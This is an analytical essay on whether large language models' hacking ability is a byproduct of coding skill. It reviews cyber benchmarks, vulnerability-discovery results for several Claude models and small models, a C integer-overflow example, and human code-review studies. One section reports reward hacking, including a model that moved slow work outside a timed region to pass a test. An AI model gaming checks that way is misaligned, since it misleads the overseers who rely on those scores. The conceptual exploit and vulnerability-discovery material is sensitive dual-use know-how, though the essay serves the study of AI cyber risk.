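# Is AI Hacking Ability a Byproduct of General Coding and Agentic Skill?

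## What would it mean for hacking ability to be a byproduct?

Over the past few years, large language models have become much better at both programming and hacking. Hacking here means finding flaws in software and using them to make a computer do what its owner forbids. One explanation, the byproduct claim, is that hacking ability rises with general skill in coding, reasoning and tool use, without training aimed at it. The rival explanation is that hacking needs targeted training, meaning security tasks or data that a developer chooses in order to improve a model's security skills.

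The answer matters to people who plan for cyberattacks. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". If hacking ability is a byproduct, planners can forecast it from general progress, because it rises with coding ability, perhaps with a lag. Otherwise, they need to know what each developer trains its models on, which outsiders mostly don't know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, counts the lack of public information about how developers build their models among the main gaps in the evidence.

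The answer matters at least as much for developers' restraint. If hacking ability is a byproduct of coding skill, every company that builds a strong coding model also gets a strong hacking model, whether or not it wants one. When the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, the think tank IAPS argued in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that such capabilities would not stay exclusive to Anthropic or to the United States. That forecast follows almost automatically if hacking ability comes with coding skill, because so many companies want to sell a coding model. If hacking ability needs targeted training, its spread depends on whether developers choose to provide it.

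### Where a model's skills come from

Developers build a model in stages, and the dispute is largely about which stage the hacking comes from.

In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The model learns whatever helps it predict the text, without anyone selecting its skills one at a time, and the text covers nearly everything people write about in public.

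Post-training then adapts the base model for use. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples from a chosen domain. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Earlier gains in capability came mainly from larger models and more pre-training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. A model that is better at coding has now often been trained on more coding tasks, so the byproduct claim is partly a claim about transfer, meaning that training a model to build and repair software also improves its ability to break software.

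Developers can do targeted training at either stage, by adding security writing to the pre-training text or by setting security exercises afterwards. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It generates training material for patching flaws, answering security questions, and writing proofs of concept, which are inputs that demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. Exercises like these suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can check whether a program crashed or whether the model obtained a secret string.

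A finished model only reads and writes, so to attack anything it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. A scaffold can be very simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes putting a program and its source code in an isolated container, starting Anthropic's ordinary coding agent there, and asking it in a paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model could then read the code, form a guess, run the program to test it, attach a debugger if needed, and write up what it found.

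The tester also sets a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write on one attempt. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its short tasks and up to 100 million for its long ones. It keeps the lower limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this limit understates what they can do. A cyber score therefore depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model, so comparing scores from different laboratories is risky.

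### The parts of an attack

"Hacking" covers several jobs, and a model may be good at one and poor at the next.

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw that an attacker could use. A standard example is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside memory for, say, 64 characters and then copies in whatever the user sends without checking the length. A longer message overwrites neighbouring memory. Discovering the flaw means noticing the missing check, perhaps among hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

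Exploit development starts from a known flaw. If a program mishandles messages that are too long, sending one will usually just crash it. An attacker who wants more has to control which bytes land where in memory, until the flaw yields an exploit primitive, a limited ability such as writing to a chosen memory address. With enough primitives, the attacker can reach arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any instructions on the target. Many systems make this harder by shuffling the location of code and data in memory on every run, so that an address that worked once will not work again. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating finding flaws with developing exploits, since an attack needs both and progress on one does not necessarily mean progress on the other.

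Both jobs get harder when the source code is missing. Companies ship much of their software only in compiled form, as machine instructions without the names and comments that help a human reader. Reverse engineering means working out what such a program does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes safeguards that allow the search for vulnerabilities in source code but block it in compiled programs. Anthropic's reason is that attackers more commonly do the latter.

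Attackers also move through networks, collecting passwords and privileges from machine to machine, because one compromised machine rarely holds what they are after. In the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, as Yan recounts in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the attackers combined a flaw in a web server with passwords stored in plain text to reach dozens of databases. This work involves a lot of exploring and keeping track, but not necessarily much difficult code.

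The byproduct claim could easily be true of some of these jobs and false of others. Spotting a missing length check seems similar to the code review programmers do every week, but ordinary programmers don't seem to do anything like arranging memory to take control of a browser.

### How testers measure it

Most cyber tests share a design. Yan breaks it into a vulnerable target inside a sandbox, some starting information, a set of tools, and a grader that checks the outcome and mostly ignores the method. The starting information matters a great deal. A model that gets only the code has to find the flaw for itself, while a model that also gets a description of the flaw, or the patch that fixed it, can skip that step. Five kinds of test recur in the evidence:

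- Knowledge questions ask what a model knows about security and do not ask it to break anything. *CyberCertBench* (2026) draws on the professional certifications that human practitioners sit.
- Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are contained puzzles in which the model must break a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Cybench, a widely used set, takes 40 of them from four human competitions.
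- Reproduction tests hand over a real program and a description of a flaw that somebody has since fixed. In CyberGym, with 1,507 such flaws, the model must write an input that crashes the old version and leaves the repaired one running.
- Exploit-building tests go on from there. ExploitGym supplies an input that already triggers the flaw and asks the model to turn it into unauthorised code execution, while ExploitBench gives credit for each rung on the way up.
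- Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must carry an attack through many dependent steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. It imitates a small corporate network that nobody is defending, and the attacker starts with a foothold already inside.

Most of the about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered in June 2026 measured how well models build exploits. Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that still left the best models much room to improve. Much of the evidence about discovery therefore has to come from flaws that models have found in real software, where it is hard to tell whether a model found more because it was better or because the search was bigger.

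### Four claims under one name

People who say hacking is a byproduct of coding may mean quite different things, and so may people who deny it. This section distinguishes four positions.

The *same-skill* claim is that hacking simply is coding, pointed at a different goal. There is no separate ability to acquire.

The *spillover* claim is that hacking is a separate skill, with its own techniques and habits of mind, but that it improves along with coding and reasoning even if nobody trains for it. On this view, training specifically for hacking adds little.

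The *spillover-plus-training* claim agrees that hacking rises unaided and adds that targeted training lifts it well above the level it would reach that way.

The *training-required* claim is that without targeted training a model stays a poor hacker, however well it codes.

| Claim | A model trained without security tasks | A model given security tasks | Two models of equal coding ability |
|---|---|---|---|
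| Same skill | Hacks as well as its coding scores imply | Gains no more at hacking than at coding | Hack equally well |
| Spillover | Improves with each generation, perhaps with a lag | Gains little that general progress would not have brought | Score close together; other general skills, such as persistence on long tasks, explain any gap |
| Spillover plus training | Improves with each generation but trails models that had the training | Jumps at hacking without a matching jump at coding | Differ according to how much security training each has had |
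| Training required | Stays near the floor | Takes off | May differ enormously |

Only the training-required claim contradicts the byproduct claim. If security training helps a model a great deal, that is evidence against the same-skill and spillover claims, but a company could still end up with a capable hacking model without trying. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls the CTF skills of earlier Claude models "byproducts" of building useful assistants, and then explains why the company assigned researchers to improve security skills directly.

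A correlation between coding scores and cyber scores fits the same-skill and spillover claims, but it also fits the training-required claim if developers put more security training into each new model, which they have commercial reasons to do. The correlation therefore can't settle which claim is right. More useful evidence comes from cases where coding skill and security training don't rise together: a strong model trained without security tasks, a single base model with and without security training, or two models that code equally well but differ in hacking ability. Even these comparisons show little unless the models are tested with matching scaffolds and token budgets.

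"Well above" is a matter of degree, probably best measured by how many months of general progress would produce the same gain as a given amount of security training. A gain equivalent to two months of progress would hardly change a forecast or a policy, but one equivalent to two years would change both. The answer may also change as models improve, because a weak model might need training in techniques that a stronger one could work out from the documentation.

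### What "not trained on cyber tasks" leaves open

The clearest test of the four claims would be a strong model with no security training. Developers sometimes describe a model in roughly those terms, but their wording varies. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and in the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company says it "intentionally avoided" such training. A developer that trained a model on some security exercises and got far more ability than it had aimed for could honestly use the Mythos wording, but not the wording of the Opus 5 launch.

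All of these phrases allow for the model having seen security material. Pre-training text from the public internet includes write-ups by people who have solved CTFs or built exploits. It also includes reports of vulnerabilities, which the US government catalogues publicly, and the patches that fixed them, often with a programmer's note explaining what was wrong. Anthropic lists public internet text among the sources for Opus 5. It mentions deduplication and classification as filters, but does not mention removing security writing. People who build cyber tests assume that models have read this material. SCONE-Bench, a test built from past cryptocurrency thefts, has a separate subset of thefts that took place after the models' training data ended because, as Yan explains, descriptions of the older ones are freely available online. Carlini and colleagues turned to undiscovered flaws partly because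 a model could not have memorised them from its training data.

A model without cyber tasks in its training is therefore like a programmer who has read extensively about security but never attempted a break-in. Its results are evidence about whether hacking needs practice, but they provide very little evidence about whether it needs security knowledge. To test that, a developer would have to filter security material out of the pre-training text.

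The boundary of a "cyber task" is blurry too. Finding and fixing the bug that makes a program crash on a malformed file is everyday software engineering, but it is also a fair part of vulnerability research. A developer could train a model on thousands of such exercises and classify them all as coding. If a model that had practised security tasks wrote some of its successor's training data, the successor might also pick up a little of the skill without training on any cyber tasks itself.

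"Trained on cyber tasks" also needs a careful definition, because a model can be trained for one part of an attack and untrained, or nearly so, for another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic worked on finding vulnerabilities, patching them and probing simulated infrastructure for weaknesses, but deliberately left out advanced exploitation and writing malware.

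## Why should a model that understands code be able to find vulnerabilities in it?

The byproduct claim is most plausible for vulnerability discovery, because searching code for a dangerous flaw is much like searching it for an ordinary bug. The argument rests on three premises.

The first reason is that a vulnerability is a kind of bug. The program does something its author did not intend, and it differs from other bugs because somebody else can gain from it.

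The second is that people find such bugs by tracing what the code would do with inputs its author did not foresee. Automated tools can find some without tracing, most commonly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. But according to *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, elite researchers find the bugs that fuzzers miss "largely by reasoning through the source code".

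The third premise is that debugging, code review and test writing all exercise the same tracing. Someone debugging a crash works backwards to where a value went wrong. A reviewer tries to think of a case in which a change fails. A model that becomes very good at this work should also become good at finding vulnerabilities.

### A length check that fails

A textbook example in C shows how much follows from the premises. This function receives two pieces of text and their lengths from a network message, and joins the text in a 256-byte buffer.

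```c
void join(const char *first, uint16_t len1,
          const char *second, uint16_t len2)
{
    char buf[256];
    uint16_t total = len1 + len2;

    if (total > sizeof buf)
        return;                     /* too long: refuse */

    memcpy(buf, first, len1);
    memcpy(buf + len1, second, len2);
    /* ... use buf ... */
}
```

A `uint16_t` is a whole number stored in 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. Anything larger wraps around and starts again from 0, like a car's odometer. Suppose a message arrives with lengths of 65,000 and 600. The true sum is 65,600, but `total` becomes 65,600 − 65,536 = 64. Since 64 is less than 256, the message passes the check, and the first `memcpy` writes 65,000 bytes into a space for 256.

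Finding this flaw and recognising its importance takes five inferences.

| Inference | Does ordinary debugging need it too? |
|---|---|
| 1. The two copies write `len1 + len2` bytes, so the function is safe only if the true sum is at most 256. | Yes |
| 2. The check uses `total`, which equals the true sum only up to 65,535. | Yes. The same wraparound explains why a counter suddenly drops to zero. |
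| 3. Any true sum from 65,536 to 65,792 wraps to 256 or less and passes. | Partly. Test writers try boundary values, but someone debugging usually starts from an input that has already failed. |
| 4. A stranger can send such lengths, because no earlier code limits them. | Partly. Tracing a value back through the program is routine, but asking whether a hostile person controls it is not. |
| 5. The extra bytes may overwrite memory that controls what the program does next, so the result could be worse than a crash. | Rarely |

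Real flaws can be very similar. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a bug in which a web page's table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit field. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

Finding a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview discovered in the operating system OpenBSD requires several inferences of the same kind. As Carlini and colleagues explain, OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that the machine at the other end of a connection has not yet acknowledged. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code checks where the acknowledged range ends but not where it starts. To cause a crash, the start has to be below one number and above another, larger one, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD compares these numbers by subtracting them, and the subtraction overflows if they are about two billion apart, so an attacker can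 choose a start far enough away that both comparisons come out true.

### Inputs that only an attacker would send

The argument first looks weak at the third inference. Programmers mostly test what users are likely to do, and no honest user sends a message with those two lengths. An attacker looks for inputs that nobody would send by accident. A model could be very good at tracing code and still never consider such inputs.

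A natural reply is that the difference is one of aim, which an instruction can supply. A February 2026 test by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic supports this. They put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with the current versions of open-source projects, standard command-line utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. They asked it to find vulnerabilities but gave it no custom scaffold or special instructions on how to use the tools. By the time they published, they had found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws.

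In their examples, the model changed its approach when one failed. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, fuzzing and a first reading of the code both found nothing. The model then searched the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it noticed an assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. The exception arises because the compression method keeps a table of limited size and inserts an extra marker whenever the table fills up. An image that keeps filling the table therefore comes out larger than it went in and overflows the buffer. A fuzzer could run every line of the library without hitting the sequence that causes the overflow.

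An experienced engineer would recognise all of this as engineering, but the test doesn't establish where the model learned it. "No special instructions" describes the scaffold and the prompt, not the training. Anthropic had already worked directly on vulnerability discovery when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, so Opus 4.6 may well have had security training too.

Training that makes a model better at coding does not always make it better at hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares versions of open models that share a starting point but differ in their post-training. The effect of coding post-training on their ability to solve capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges ranged from substantial harm to clear improvement, depending on whether the training material taught the security reasoning that the challenges required. This result doesn't refute the broader claim that models get better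 at both coding and hacking as they improve overall, because solving a CTF challenge takes more than finding a vulnerability, and narrow training can damage a model's other skills.

### Whether a flaw matters

The fourth and fifth inferences concern whether an attacker can reach a flaw and what the attacker could do with it. The fourth mostly takes more tracing, so a strong coding model should manage it. The fifth is harder because a flaw's seriousness depends on how people use the software and whom its owners have decided to trust, and much of that isn't in the code.

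The evidence on how well models judge the severity of flaws is mixed. Carlini and colleagues had professional security contractors check 198 reports from Mythos Preview, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A larger check produced weaker results. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws in these projects that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings.

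The software's maintainers were harsher still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The three samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that judges who know a project better are more likely to find that the model overrated the danger. We would expect this if the model lacks local knowledge of the project. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, suspects that the model was giving generic ratings and that a prompt written by a specialist would produce better ones.

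Defenders can often do without this judgement. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test whether a bug is usable. It rates bugs by the symptoms of the crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit any memory error with enough effort. By that standard, 180 of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 were high-severity, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Attackers, however, need a flaw they can exploit, so the gap between understanding code and judging danger probably hinders them more than defenders.

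### Restraint about false alarms

Searching for vulnerabilities requires restraint, because it means reading a great deal of code that is fine. Someone who suspects every line will catch every flaw, but their findings will be useless. Debugging doesn't train this restraint very well, because the person debugging normally knows that something is wrong.

The best-known illustration comes from the AI security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), its founder, Fort, gave eight small or cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

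Then a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the function. Fort checked six models three times each. Every run on the flawed code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one, so the perfect score means much less. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned for detection also struggled to learn the difference between vulnerable code and its patched version.

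Another of Fort's tests is harder to reconcile with the shared-skill argument, because it requires only tracing. A short Java program seems to put a user's text into a database query, which would be a classic vulnerability. The text is in a list that the query reads from, but the program has deleted the item before it, so the positions shift and the query gets a harmless constant instead. Several small models traced this correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost track of which item the list returned, and many other large models failed too. The model that gave the best account of the OpenBSD flaw also got this much easier test wrong. Perhaps the code's resemblance to a familiar vulnerability affected the answers more than what the code did. One snippet is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's tracing skill can vary a lot between pieces of code, so a good coding score doesn't guarantee good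 tracing when the code looks suspicious.

A model needs less restraint in reporting bugs if it can test its suspicions. Mozilla's early audits with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false positives to be practical. Audits became practical with a scaffold in which the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and discards whatever it can't reproduce. When Anthropic searched Firefox this way with Opus 4.6, it sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Carlini and colleagues say that every one described a real bug. Not all of these bugs were vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search covered nearly 6,000 files in two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

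This reply considerably strengthens the byproduct claim, because coding agents learn to write tests and run them. It works best for flaws that corrupt memory, which either crash the program or show up in a standard checking tool. If a flaw lets one user read another's files, the program keeps running normally, with no crash to detect. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory corruption partly because it is easy to verify, so their results are evidence about the kind of flaw for which false alarms matter least.

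### From a supplied snippet to a whole codebase

Recognising a flaw in a supplied function is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, because someone has already chosen the function. In Fort's FreeBSD test, the prompt also explained that the dangerous length came from the network. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not cover a whole codebase. The core of FreeBSD has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, so a model that raised a false alarm on one in ten files without flaws would produce about 3,500 false reports, mixed in with the real flaws.

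Fort then ran a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that gives every file to a small model. The model first writes a briefing on where untrusted input enters the file, then looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings sceptically over several rounds. On the file with the showcase flaw, a slightly different set of six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in only one of 18. Across the whole FreeBSD core, hundreds of findings survived the review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

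So even weak general models can recognise plenty of memory flaws if they look at everything. But the scanner's prompts contained advice on common classes of C flaw, and Fort names this security knowledge as one of the things that make up for a weaker model. Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos Preview supplied much less guidance. It had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-ranked files. The strong model had to work out where to look, whereas a person had written down part of that knowledge for the weak ones. This difference is evidence that stronger models contain more security knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they learned it from general training.

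### Better models or bigger searches?

Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, but said it had not seen the model find any bug that an elite human couldn't have found.

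Such totals can depend on more than the model's skill. Anthropic points out that Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6. But in between, Mozilla had built its own system for running many searches at once, removing duplicates and sorting the results. Mozilla credits both that system and the better models.

Epoch AI raises the same doubt about the whole surge in reported flaws. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded high and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mostly that it produces fewer false positives and rates severity more accurately, which saves human reviewers a lot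 of time.

The strongest support for this view comes from curl, a data transfer tool that is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when a scan with Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities. One was real, with low severity. Epoch counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts three as false positives and one as an ordinary bug. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was finding more advanced flaws than earlier tools had.

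Epoch infers that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but the scan did not show that curl was nearly free of flaws. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that curl later had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, some of them found by AISLE. Unless all 12 were introduced after the scan, it missed some. It is hard to rank models on a single scan, especially when the competing tools had months to find the easier bugs first.

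The Glasswing ledger also can't establish how reliable the findings are. Of 26,153 findings, Garrity counted 202 that maintainers had fixed and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn, and therefore questioned the company's claim that over 90% were real. But maintainers still had another 2,096, and withdrawing a report takes less time than fixing software, so an early count probably makes the findings look worse than they are.

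### Do coding exercises teach models to look for loopholes?

A more specific hypothesis than the shared-skill argument is that some coding training teaches something closer to hacking than to ordinary programming. The automatic checks used in reinforcement learning are imperfect, and a model that gets past one can score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a post by the machine-learning researcher uberdavid, argues that this is how Mythos Preview became so good at security. In one case cited in the post, the model found that a test timed only part of a program and moved the slow work into the part that wasn't timed. On this account, every flawed exercise trains the model to find an assumption the designers made and break it. uberdavid calls the post "informed speculation", and Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained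 the model.

Research supports the early steps. Coding exercises do sometimes accept wrong answers, and they are hard to repair. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an AI judge declared seven such tasks fixed when only one was. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links reinforcement learning to substantially higher rates of reward hacking on identical tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two open models on flawed coding exercises, and both then also cheated in exercises with a different structure.

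The last step, from cheating on exercises to finding flaws in real software, is still a hypothesis, and no published experiment seems to have measured it. Studies of reward hacking mostly record how often a model cheats, which may reflect willingness more than skill. The loopholes can also be very easy to exploit. Those described in *Maco-RL* (2026) were mainly leaked answers, which the models got by looking up the official fix in the project's history or copying the missing code from a duplicate elsewhere on the machine. That takes some resourcefulness, and Opus 4.6 also made good use of GhostScript's history. But in that case the old fix was only a clue, and the model still had to work out where else the same mistake could occur.

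A developer could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, leaving the loopholes in for one copy and closing them for the other, and then comparing how many vulnerabilities each copy finds. If the first copy found many more, hacking ability would still be a byproduct of coding training, but some of it would come from loopholes that developers already have good reasons to close.

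## Do good programmers make good hackers?

Human professionals offer a rough test of whether programming and hacking are the same skill. If they are, a programmer who can find an ordinary bug should find a vulnerability about as easily. In experiments, many programmers miss even simple vulnerabilities, for at least three possible reasons. They may not know the kind of attack that a flaw allows, they may know about it but not be looking for it, or they may be looking but have too little practice at adversarial search, which means searching for inputs that no honest user would send.

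In an AI model, a sentence of instructions can fix a lack of attention and reading can fix a lack of knowledge, but practice is closer to what targeted training would supply.

### What changes when developers are looking

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of attention in a randomised experiment. The researchers recruited 150 people online, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional development experience, and asked them to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities. If a database query failed, the program copied the query into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now defeat quickly.

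One group got no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security problems, and also gave two of those groups a checklist.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Review it for security | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
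| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

A short instruction raised detection from 3% to 46% for one flaw and from 21% to 61% for the other. Many of these developers could evidently recognise both flaws but were reviewing the code for other things. Developers who missed the logged password without the instruction most often gave the same explanation.

The checklists made no significant difference, and neither did years of professional experience. Among people who missed MD5 despite the instruction, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. That may be why the checklists didn't help. A reviewer reminded to check how the program protects passwords could still miss the problem if they didn't know that MD5 is weak.

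People also write more secure code when they are told to make it secure. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those told to make the system secure achieved at least some protection.

### An attack without a familiar pattern

An earlier experiment shows when attention is not enough. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a Java program for managing employees' holidays. The program had two versions. Both accepted input that they should have checked, but the consequences differed.

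In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type something that changed the command. This is SQL injection, which textbooks cover and a web comic made famous. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number and benefit in a way the owner didn't intend. Spotting this second flaw takes little security knowledge, but there is no famous example to remember.

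Before the researchers mentioned security, 52 of 80 reviewers found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 found the unchecked number. The detection rate was about three times as high for the injection. (The paper describes the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds.) The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let reviewers who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number.

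The warning therefore helped a lot when reviewers had a pattern to recall and much less when they didn't. The remaining 45 may have lacked knowledge, since anyone who had learned to distrust unchecked quantities would probably have spotted the problem. They may equally have lacked practice, since someone in the habit of trying hostile values would have tried a negative number without knowing the pattern. The reviewers' own explanations don't show which is right. Ten said they hadn't paid enough attention, nine had focused on other aspects of the code, and six cited a lack of knowledge or experience.

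Eight more mistook a different problem for the vulnerability. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, a mishandled corner case, to check that people were taking the task seriously. This allows an unusually direct comparison between debugging and finding vulnerabilities. About half the participants found the bug, but finding it did not significantly predict finding the vulnerability.

If programming and hacking are the same skill, people who found the bug should also have been more likely to find the vulnerability. But with only one bug and one vulnerability per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. How often participants reviewed code and how much they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own did predict success in the first review. These may reflect practice and a habit of attention, respectively, though both measures are self-reported.

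The participants in both experiments were volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity. Some would probably have searched harder at work.

### Reviewers with a reason to search

Paid reviewers who know they are looking for vulnerabilities also miss a lot. The Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities* reports on 30 people hired to review a small web application for security. None of them found all seven known vulnerabilities. Their effectiveness was low overall, varied widely, and did not correlate with experience or education. Inattention to security can't explain these misses, so the study suggests that the reviewers lacked knowledge or practice.

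Some of the variation among reviewers may reflect their willingness to call something a flaw rather than their skill. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The small AI models that found a famous FreeBSD flaw had the same problem, as they often reported the flaw in the repaired code too.

These studies suggest only that, among people who can already program, more years of experience don't reliably make them better at security review. They don't show that programming skill is unimportant, because years of experience are a poor measure of skill and nearly everyone in the studies could already read the code. A person who couldn't program would presumably have found almost nothing.

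The contest Build It, Break It, Fix It gave programmers a reason to think about security from the start. Teams wrote a program to a specification, attacked one another's programs, and repaired their own. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues) analysed 94 submissions from programmers with at least some security experience. According to TechBeacon's *3 application security fundamentals every developer should know*, the teams found 866 exploits, which traced back to 182 vulnerabilities. Simple slips were less common than conceptual errors, such as failing to choose a random starting value for encryption, and complex flaws, such as failing to check whether someone had altered the data.

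The conceptual errors support the knowledge explanation, since a programmer who doesn't know why the starting value must be random won't fix the problem by concentrating harder. But the contest also gives some support to the byproduct claim, because the people who found those vulnerabilities were programmers too, and they found many once the rules rewarded them for attacking.

### How specialists search

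If practice matters, it should show in how specialists work. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) studied 16 people with at least three years' experience working out what compiled programs do. Each participant chose a program they had recently examined and repeated the work on a shared screen while an interviewer asked about their decisions.

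The participants generally started with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 listed the program's text strings and its calls to outside functions to see which parts might matter. They then scanned the promising parts for recognisable patterns, formed hypotheses about what the code did, and tested them, usually by running the program under conditions they chose. The results led them to new hypotheses, which they tested in turn.

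Research on how ordinary programmers understand code describes most of the same steps, including scanning for patterns, guessing and testing. The overview is the exception, because a programmer fixing a bug usually knows roughly where to look and can consult documentation or colleagues. Reverse engineers also used more kinds of clue. Programmers struggle when a program lacks meaningful names, but the reverse engineers could infer a lot from the shape of the code and the compiler's choice of instructions.

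In one case, a participant wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before writing anything to it. Two of the four paths through the relevant function wrote to the memory, and the other two returned an error value that made the program exit before the read, so the attack was impossible. Any competent programmer could follow this reasoning, but fewer would have thought to ask the question.

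Experience helped the participants decide what to examine, recognise possible vulnerabilities and choose how to test them. Votipka and colleagues had similarly found, in earlier interviews with 25 hackers and software testers, that experts at finding vulnerabilities relied heavily on prior experience. This fits the practice explanation, but experience also brings knowledge, and we can't separate the effects of practice and knowledge by observing experts. The study of reverse engineers also didn't compare them with ordinary programmers or measure how well their methods worked.

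A better test would follow programmers and non-programmers through security training and compare their progress. If the programmers learned much faster, hacking would be a separate skill that builds on programming, which is close to the spillover-plus-training claim.

### Is the "security mindset" a skill?

Security specialists say that other programmers lack a "security mindset". In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), Bruce Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address was on the card.

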